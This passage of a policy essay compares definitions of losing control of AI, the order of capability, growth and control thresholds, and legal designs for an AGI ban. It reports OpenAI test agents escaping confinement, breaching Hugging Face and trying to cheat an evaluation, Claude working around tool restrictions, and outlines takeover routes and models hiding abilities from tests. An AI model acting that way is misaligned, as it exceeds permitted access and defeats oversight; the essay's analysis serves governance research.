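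Casper and Mindermann write that loss of control could come about as AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, and they call for research on how to keep institutions under meaningful human control. This gradual loss of control also fits Chin and colleagues' account, because people would no longer be able to achieve goals they once could.

Some critics argue that people can't lose control they never had. Nobody planned the world economy, and most voters have little influence over it. This objection works against a definition that requires complete control, but not against one that measures a decline. If a national strike could bring down a government in 1975 but would go unnoticed in 2055, strikers will have lost influence, even though they never ran the country. Kulveit and colleagues suggest estimating how far people have been disempowered, which would at least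 show the direction of change. It would not give a date on which control was lost, so anyone drafting a law or contract that needs one would have to choose it arbitrarily.

### Two incidents as a test

Two incidents from 2026 show how much the choice of definition matters.

The breach of Hugging Face in July happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents running on an unreleased research model carried out most of the breach. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and shared discoveries with one another, which they were not supposed to do. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Much of this effort did not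 help them cheat, because many agents already had the answers that OpenAI's scoring required.

The sequence of events matters for the definitions. An agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity in late May. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI's security staff closed some of the gaps without understanding what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had found new ways out. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July it traced the Hugging Face breach to its agents. The agents had obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

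The other incident is a collection of smaller ones, described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, when it should not have, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

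| Definition | OpenAI's agents | Claude's actions |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | No |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes on a broad reading | Yes on a broad reading |
| RAND | Arguable | Probably not |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes | Yes |
| IST | Arguable | Probably not |
| Stix and colleagues | No, a deviation | No, a deviation |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, for the companies involved | Yes, on particular tasks |

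The July breach does not count as loss of control under the International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus, because OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew about them. The company had to isolate the research model and delay some of its training, but regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Even if the breach had cost $100 million, it would score 54 on Stix and colleagues' scale, well below their boundary of 62.

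Under the bill, the answer is the opposite, because meeting any one of its seven conditions is enough. OpenAI's agents met several of them. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Claude's actions also qualify because they went beyond what its operators intended. The requirement of harm to humanity appears only in the last condition and, read naturally, doesn't apply to the others. Taken literally, the bill would therefore also cover a chatbot that writes 250 words when its user asked for 200.

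The EU Code covers both incidents if it is enough that people could not reliably direct the models, but neither if people must also have lost the ability to shut them down. Even under the first reading, the requirement of a significant effect on the market would probably exclude Claude's actions. Under RAND's definition, oversight clearly failed in July, so whether that incident counts depends on whether the consequences were "potentially catastrophic". They were not catastrophic for Hugging Face, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and agents with the same access and a more destructive task could have done far more damage.

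IST's wording is the hardest to apply because it depends on what an operator can do. On 12 July, OpenAI had the technical means to stop its agents but did not know there was anything to stop. Whether OpenAI could "prevent or constrain" them depends on whether an ability counts when the operator does not know it needs to use it.

Chin and colleagues' account fits this situation best. OpenAI could still intervene, but its control loop did not work because its sensing had failed. OpenAI lost control of the test but not of the company. Hugging Face temporarily lost control of some of its own servers, but humanity as a whole suffered no irreversible loss.

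### When to start the clock

Loss of control could be defined more precisely, for example as an operator being unable to stop a system within 24 hours. This would replace "reliably" and "extremely costly" with a time limit that an investigator can check.

The answer then depends on when the 24 hours begin. If they begin when a system first breaks out of its limits, OpenAI missed the deadline, since almost eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access and the day it began stopping the tests. If they begin when the operator realises what is happening, OpenAI may well have met it. The second definition also rewards a company for not monitoring its systems, because the 24 hours never begin if it notices nothing.

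Measuring time from the breakout avoids this, and makes monitoring part of what control means. Two companies could run identical models, and only the one with worse alarms might count as having lost control. But the rule would also cover a harmless breakout that a company discovered two days late, as some of Claude's may have been. A regulator could exclude such cases by also requiring that the system gained access to something important, such as another company's servers or its own weights. The regulator would then have to list what is important, and could leave something out.

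## Which threshold is crossed first?

The choice of definition matters if AI crosses the capability, impact and control thresholds years apart. A government that waited for economic growth to accelerate might find that people had lost control of AI long before. If AI crossed all three thresholds in the same month, governments could watch whichever was easiest to measure.

AI needs some capability before it can transform an economy or escape human control. People disagree about what follows and how soon.

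### Why control might go before growth

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, will probably come before growth in world output reaches perhaps 9% a year, about three times the recent rate.

Faster growth and the point of no return would each come some time after AI gained the capabilities needed to cause it. They would coincide only if both sets of capabilities arrived together and the delays were about equal. Kokotajlo sees no reason to assume this, so he puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses growth to judge how close the danger is. He then lists nine ways people could lose control before growth speeds up.

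An AI system might learn to win political struggles or wars before it could run an economy, since people have guessed wrongly before about which skills would be hard to automate. Price could lead to the same order, because automating most jobs requires AI that costs less than workers do, while a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI adviser. Conquest can also be faster than economic change. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, whereas companies have to test new products, build factories and displace established competitors to accelerate the world economy. Kokotajlo later added Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation might keep AI from transforming the economy until it was powerful enough to get round the rules.

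An AI with bad goals might only need to neutralise the people who would oppose it, rather than take over, because delay would then work in its favour. In 2020 Kokotajlo described these opponents as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who wrote blog posts. If the method for making the AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to persuade powerful people that it had worked, and plenty of respected experts would probably be saying so already. A company or government that dismissed the risks could also use AI to win this argument, even if the AI had no goals of its own. Persuasion software could also damage public debate so badly that people could no longer solve the problem.

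Superpowers in a cold war might also hold back growth by keeping their best AI off the market, even if it could speed up the economy. Or someone could cause an existential catastrophe with AI, by accident or on purpose, before anyone used it to accelerate growth. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of actors could already cause such a catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth.

The pace of research could also matter. If the important skills are closely related, AI might go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well and cheaply, and growth would accelerate only after the point of no return. Research tools might also improve so fast that, by the time one generation had raised growth, a later and more dangerous one already existed, which Kokotajlo calls a "sonic boom". The ninth entry on his list covers routes he hasn't thought of.

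A long list of routes makes it more likely that at least one comes true, but the routes aren't independent. Several require an AI with its own goals and great political skill, and those all fail if nobody builds one. One could also write an equally long list of ways for ordinary software to accelerate growth first. The argument is convincing evidence that growth is an unreliable warning sign, but weaker evidence that the point of no return will probably come first. Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive and accepts that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates.

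### The precedent of 1700

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks people elsewhere had by then passed a point of no return, because they could do little to stop Europeans from dominating the world. But world output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth didn't really pick up until about 1850.

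However, growth had already begun to pick up in at least one of the conquering countries. By common historical estimates, the British population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. The change would have been much easier to see in Britain than in the world total. If AI follows the same pattern, growth in the leading countries or in the AI companies would give an earlier warning than world output. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on the analogy, since it isn't clear what in colonial history corresponds to an AI that its makers have failed to align.

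### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff Kokotajlo was criticising, was not persuaded. In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier products. They could therefore deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one. Christiano also objected to the historical precedent, an objection Kokotajlo takes seriously.

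Short product cycles would weaken the routes that depend on slow deployment, but not those that depend on hoarded technology or ruined public debate. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but kept his view. He said he would welcome more objections because many people shared Christiano's position.

Even if output accelerates gradually, this might not warn people that they are about to lose control. Kokotajlo imagines a government that requisitions the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Shortages of compute and restrictions on the AGI then slow further progress, so world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, even though people had lost control before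 growth accelerated.

Kokotajlo also describes the reverse, in which profitable AI products and a series of small failures alarm everyone well in advance, but companies take years to deploy the technology. By the time they do, far more advanced systems exist, and economic growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year. Christiano's test would call this a fast takeoff, although people had plenty of warning.

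### Growth while people stay in control

The economy could also pass Cotra's threshold for transformative AI while every system still shut down when told to.

One reason to expect this order is the business incentive that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. If companies avoid systems they can't oversee, the systems that raise output may mostly be ones that people can control. But this incentive is more likely to keep companies from using systems that disobey often than ones that disobey rarely. An agent that follows instructions in 9,999 tasks out of 10,000 would be an excellent product, and a company might sell millions of copies before anyone understood why it disobeyed in the remaining task.

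Control could also be lost after the growth, and because of it. In one of Kokotajlo's examples of a point of no return, AI makes so much money that no government will slow it down. Gradual disempowerment could begin with an economic boom too. If growth comes first, people get a visible warning and some time to respond, but they may be less willing to do so while they are getting richer.

### Capability without either

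AI could also be very capable for years without speeding up growth or causing a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its economic effects to come after a long delay, as electricity's did. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who explain that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly restructuring, so they may at first reduce output, productivity and employment.

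High prices could have the same result. If the $10,000-an-hour AGI obeyed its owners, they might use it only for a few scientific problems. It would meet most capability definitions of AGI, but a labour ministry might see no effect on employment for a decade.

### Time horizons in late 2026

METR measures capability with time horizons, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. An agent with a 27-hour horizon may need much less than 27 hours to do a task that takes an expert that long.

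In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume AGI is far off should reconsider once AI can complete, on its own, software projects lasting several weeks. On this trend, models would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in under six months, though they would still fail half the time on tasks of that length.

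The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a model with a measured horizon of 27 hours could really have one of anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Equal multiples of the time horizon also aren't always equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

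Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in January that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered the guess much too conservative. The November figure was close to the January guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*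 that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI's use inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A long horizon on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that a firm could hand over a job of the same length to AI.

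### Output in late 2026

The economy has changed much less. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Spending on them had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra money went on imports, which don't add to US output. The boom raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. Furman stresses that these estimates come from just one model.

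These figures measure spending on AI and exclude any gain in productivity. Furman sees signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found small and mixed effects on jobs, and thought that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had causes older than generative AI.

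Investors expect much more. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects that spending on US data centres will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country spent on railways or motorways during their construction booms. Construction on that scale could raise growth for a while, and observers might mistake that growth for AI transforming the economy.

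Furman expects modest productivity gains from AI. In July he told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). His best guess was that annual productivity growth would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, rather than to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. He estimated that perhaps a tenth of firms had learned to use AI well. Most had hardly started, and some had become less productive because their staff were spending time learning to use it. He expected further gains even if the models never improved again.

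### What the evidence shows about the order

By late 2026, AI capability had risen far ahead of economic output. This counts against the prediction that the two would rise together, but it fits all three orders above, since each begins with a rise in capability.

The longer firms take to put a new model to use, the more likely Kokotajlo's "sonic boom" becomes, while a short delay supports Christiano. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best models will have horizons ten times as long after a one-year delay, and about 1,000 times as long after three years.

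The delay between capability and economic impact looks long so far. Models could do hour-long tasks in March 2025, but Federal Reserve economists who did most of their analysis in June 2026 found little effect on productivity. But those early models may not have been good enough to justify reorganising a company, in which case the delay should be measured from more recent models and has only just begun.

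AI companies can use their own models immediately, so AI may speed up research on AI before it speeds up anything else. According to Newsroom America, a METR study suggests that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This would be evidence for the "sonic boom", but outsiders can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

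Control has also failed on a small scale while the economy was growing at an ordinary rate, as when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July. Failures of control can evidently come before an economic transformation. OpenAI stopped its agents, so the breach was not a point of no return. Kokotajlo lists small failures that people can learn from as one of the conditions of a slow takeoff, so by his standard the breach is mildly encouraging if developers do learn from it.

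Some of his routes would not show up in any of this evidence. Time horizons, output and incident reports might all look much as they do now even if officials were trusting a faulty safety method or public debate was getting worse.

### How wording moves forecasts

Most forecasts of advanced AI concern capability or work, and small changes in the question can move the answer by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for example, the median forecast was 2047 for AI that can do every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

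One question was about when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was about when people could build machines that would do the same for every occupation. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap between the answers to the need for economic deployment as well as capability in full automation. But for both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the dates should be close together. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from the wording. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a machine doing any given task than replacing a nurse.

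Sarma and colleagues note that framing the question differently can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years, even with the same definition. The estimates have moved further since the previous survey, a year earlier, when the two medians were 2060 and 2164.

The 2023 figures are best read as a record of opinion at the time, because respondents gave them before companies released models that reason at length. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years, but none of these forecasts covers when people might lose control of AI.

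### A strict economic threshold

A demanding definition can make a fast-approaching technology look remote. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance at 0.4%. The paper was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges gave AGI by 2043 a probability of about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must already exist and be in large-scale use by 2043.

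They broke the outcome into ten steps, estimated the chance of each step given that the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied those chances together.

| Step by 2043 | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
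| Production of chips and power rises massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The estimate includes steps for low cost, robots and mass production because its threshold is economic. A system that could do all cognitive work would meet many capability definitions whatever it cost, and without robots or mass production. Removing those three steps and keeping the other estimates the same raises the probability to about 9%, more than twenty times the original figure. This comparison is rough because the later estimates assume that the earlier steps have succeeded.

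Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. Even a 90% chance for every step would give only 35% overall. They defend the method by arguing that every step is necessary and that each estimate already assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Some of the estimates may also be out of date. For example, the spending that Van Nieuwerburgh projects is a reason to raise the 46% estimate for chips and power.

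Their threshold also excludes some of the most dangerous possibilities. They point out that if an AI designed a weapon that could kill everyone, its price and other skills would be irrelevant, because it would only have to design one such weapon. They leave such cases aside because they take the contest to be about AI that does useful work in bulk. Their 0.4% estimate is therefore compatible with a much higher chance that people lose control of AI by 2043, before it has transformed the economy.

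## Can a rule based on loss of control act before control is lost?

A law against losing control of AI has to apply before control is lost, because afterwards there may be nobody able to enforce the law. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernandez argues that some proposals for banning AGI would fail for this reason.

### Precursors instead of outcomes

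Hernandez criticises proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that if a system becomes illegal only once it causes extinction, no one will be left to enforce the ban. She says lawmakers should instead ban precursors, the features of a system that make extinction possible. Her illustrative examples include the ability to replicate without help and the ability to deceive people systematically.

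The precursors have to be precise because companies will look for ways around them. Hernandez, who has worked as a corporate lawyer, compares this to tax avoidance. Multinationals can prove with audited books that their arrangements are legal, yet by her rough estimate they still do about 80% of what the law was meant to stop. She thinks a ban on AGI could not survive avoidance on that scale, even though a tax system can.

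Like Aguirre, she wants strict liability, but starting as soon as a system crosses the line, whether or not it has hurt anyone. American export law already works like this, since supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence regardless of intent. Her example of European product liability fits less well because a manufacturer, however careful it was, is liable only after a defective product causes damage.

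Strict liability is another reason to make the rule precise, because it would be unfair to punish a company that could not have known it was breaking the law. The penalty also has to be large enough to deter violations. If a company expects to earn $20 billion from a forbidden model and regulators catch half of all offenders, any fine below $40 billion leaves the company better off on average.

### The nuclear comparison

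Hernandez takes nuclear agreements as her model. She writes that they set limits inspectors can measure, rather than banning "whatever weapons might end humanity". The limits she cites are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium and, for missiles, a payload of 500 kg carried 300 km.

Her figures are nearly right. The 2022 safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, gives 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, it gives 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 rather than 25 kg of uranium in total. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, so at the lowest enrichment the limit is 125 kg of uranium.

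The IAEA uses both figures to plan inspections. It calls them "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which someone might be able to make a bomb. A country can lawfully hold far more plutonium as long as inspectors can account for it. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, explains that people often mistake the figure for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. The IAEA is short of money and would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same, so the question is politically charged. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to divide the quantities by about eight, which would make the plutonium figure about 1 kg.

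The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a legally non-binding understanding among 35 countries. It restricts exports, so members can still build such missiles. They have agreed to refuse almost all requests to export them, but the only absolute prohibition is on exporting factories for making them. The regime supplements its numerical limits with a rule about purpose. Since 2003, members have also had to control unlisted goods if the buyer may intend to use them to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

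The Non-Proliferation Treaty also relies on words rather than a numerical limit. Countries with nuclear weapons promise not to help others "manufacture" them, and Jonas (2014) devoted a law review article, *Ambiguity Defines the NPT*, to what that word means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a better precedent for a binding number, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

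The nuclear comparison therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Hernandez makes. A precise number can help inspectors know what to look for, even if it isn't the point where danger begins. Choosing that number is harder for AI. Physicists understand bombs well enough to argue sensibly about whether 8 kg is too high a threshold, but one commenter on her post points out that nobody knows the equivalent of a critical mass for AGI, and that an experiment to find it might create an AGI.

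### Does the law need precise terms?

Hernandez quotes Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who asks whether a fuzzy definition of AGI would be a problem, since the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. For example, courts routinely decide whether a killing was murder, which depends on what the killer intended. Hernandez replies that society can absorb a mistaken verdict in a murder trial but not a mistake about AGI. Many ordinary crimes also carry prison sentences, which discourage people from coming close to breaking the law, whereas she expects an AGI ban to rely on fines.

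Her reply shows that mistakes would have serious consequences, but not that a precise law would lead to fewer of the worst ones. People may stay further from a legal limit if they are unsure where it is. A lawyer in Tokyo said that Japan's tax authority uses this effect. It punishes companies that break the spirit of the law, even if the text allows what they did, and publishes non-binding answers to their questions. The lawyer suggested that an AI authority could do the same. Hernandez worries that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules.

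The Japanese approach also depends on people trusting the authority to use its discretion fairly. A government might give such discretion to its own regulator, but the United States and China are unlikely to give it to each other. Precise terms therefore matter more in a treaty than in a national law.

Another commenter thought Hernandez was asking too much of campaigners, who can call for an "AGI ban" without drafting it, just as Americans called for an assault weapons ban and left the details to the statute. Hernandez accepts that a campaign can talk about extinction, but thinks campaigners need an answer when a lawmaker asks exactly what they want to prohibit. She also conceded that she had overstated how many proposals define AGI by outcome, after a reader objected that most of those they had seen limit computing power.

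### Banning an ability

Hernandez claims that the ban would come too late. That would be true if it applied only after a system had caused extinction, but the definition she criticises covers whatever "could lead to" extinction, and a system might be able to cause extinction long before it did so.

Traffic law has some rules that apply only after harm has occurred and others that apply before it. Police can charge a driver with causing death by dangerous driving only after someone has died, but dangerous driving is an offence even if no one is hurt. The blood alcohol limit applies earlier still, because a driver who is over it breaks the law even while driving well.

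Similarly, a rule that defines loss of control as an event can't apply until the event happens, whereas a rule based on what a system could do, or on whether its overseers can show that they control it, can apply earlier. A rule based on an event can still act in time if small losses of control come before large ones. For example, a government could require any developer whose model escapes from a test to stop training until the developer understands why. This rule would have applied to OpenAI in July 2026, but it wouldn't help if nobody could reverse the first escape.

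A ban on an ability is hard to enforce because it requires proof that a system has the ability. Police can measure alcohol with a breath test, but no comparable test shows whether a model could take control from people. A developer also has to train a model before anyone can test it, and by then it may already be dangerous. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but they use training compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

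### How rules drift from their purpose

Any such proxy can stop serving its purpose. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem* compares this to a well-known failure in AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, expecting this to make it try to finish the race. Instead, the program drove in circles and scored more by collecting the same bonuses repeatedly, while crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire.

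Lawmakers sometimes regulate something that is easy to define but turns out not to match what they care about. In 1992 the US Congress required buyers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties as part of the price, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. An early MP3 player copied music only from hard drives, so a court ruled that the law didn't apply to it. The law was obsolete within six years. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars was too broad. It accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal it and write another.

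Better training methods can let dangerous models stay below a compute threshold, while cheaper computing can let more developers cross it, including those with harmless models. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a simple image classifier that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Buyers could also get around the American export limits on fast computers in the 1990s by linking many permitted machines into a cluster more powerful than a forbidden one.

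Hernandez expects companies to design their models to stay under compute thresholds and would rather ban abilities. But a test is also a proxy for the ability it measures, so developers could evade it too. A developer could train a model to hide its ability to self-replicate during a test, or split the ability between two models so that neither shows it when tested alone.

Precision also doesn't help if the proxy is badly chosen. A commenter on Hernandez's post argues that the US ban on assault weapons was largely about how guns looked. The ban listed models and features in detail, but some hunting rifles that remained legal were more powerful.

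The Institute for Law & AI recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the rule is working, and let an agency update it quickly. The US Commerce Department has shown that fast updates are possible. After the department restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them. In October 2023 the department announced a ban on the modified chips that took effect in less than a week. By then, Nvidia had had about a year to sell them.

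### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most detailed attempt to turn the fear of uncontrollable AI into measurable limits. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would begin with the United States and China, and other countries would join later.

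The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system had this ability, so the draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector has to prove only how much compute a developer used, not what the model could do or what the developer intended. This is close to the strict liability that Hernandez asks for.

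The limits apply to training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Post-training here means further training of an existing model, including models that predate the agreement.

| Compute used in training | New model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Monitored, needs approval | Monitored, needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Monitored, needs approval | Banned |
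| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Before a monitored run, the government responsible would have to report the code, data and expected compute to a new international body. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The body could pause training if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

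Inspectors can't enforce a limit on calculations unless they know where the computers are. The draft therefore requires owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory.

At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so training a forbidden new model on unmonitored chips would be very slow. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would be easier to break. The same chips could reach it in about ten weeks, or five months at a more realistic half speed, and a cluster that size is small enough to keep at home.

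The ban would cover models that companies were already building when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another on that scale without special permission. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods could reduce the amount needed.

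Neither compute nor the number of chips measures whether people can control a model. The draft would ban a perfectly obedient model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and allow a disobedient one trained with 10²¹. Scher and colleagues accept that this would mean giving up useful AI. Hernandez thinks governments are unlikely to agree to halt all frontier development, and that a ban has to permit beneficial progress. The draft is as precise as she wants, but Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

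### When training gets cheaper

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If it falls by a factor of k each year, a threshold that stays the same lets through models that would once have needed R times as much compute after

ln R / ln k

years. A month after publishing the draft, Scher (2025) argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that k could be much higher than 3. For each of several capability levels, Scher looked at how quickly the smallest amount of compute that had reached it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median result was a 16-fold fall per year and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Scher's own forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

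| Yearly fall in compute needed | A 10²⁴ FLOP run matches an earlier 10²⁵ FLOP run after | An unmonitored 10²² FLOP run matches an earlier 10²⁴ FLOP run after | One H100 can do the work of 16 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months | 11 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 8 months |

After just over four years at the slowest of these rates, developers could, without telling anyone, train the equivalent of a model that the draft now bans. At Scher's own estimate, they could do so after a year and a half.

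The higher figures are uncertain. Scher's method gave a fall of about 2-fold a year at one capability level and nearly 30,000-fold at another. Critics also pointed out that developers may have tuned newer models to do well on the benchmarks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all close to 3- or 4-fold. Small models can also improve by learning from larger ones, which would become harder if nobody could train new large models.

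A cap might slow the fall in another way. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining to innovations that help more as compute grows. Developers who had to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP would benefit less from them, so the threshold would last longer than the table suggests.

To keep its precise rule working, the draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea but is necessary here. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But the restriction is vague, because it covers methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance",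 and researchers could argue for years about what "significantly" means.

The thresholds would also have to change over time. A limit on training compute has to fall to keep covering the same abilities, so it reaches smaller and smaller users, whereas the 1990s limit on computer exports had to rise. Scher and colleagues expect that, without restrictions on research, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. The log-perplexity limits that OpenAI proposed would avoid this problem.

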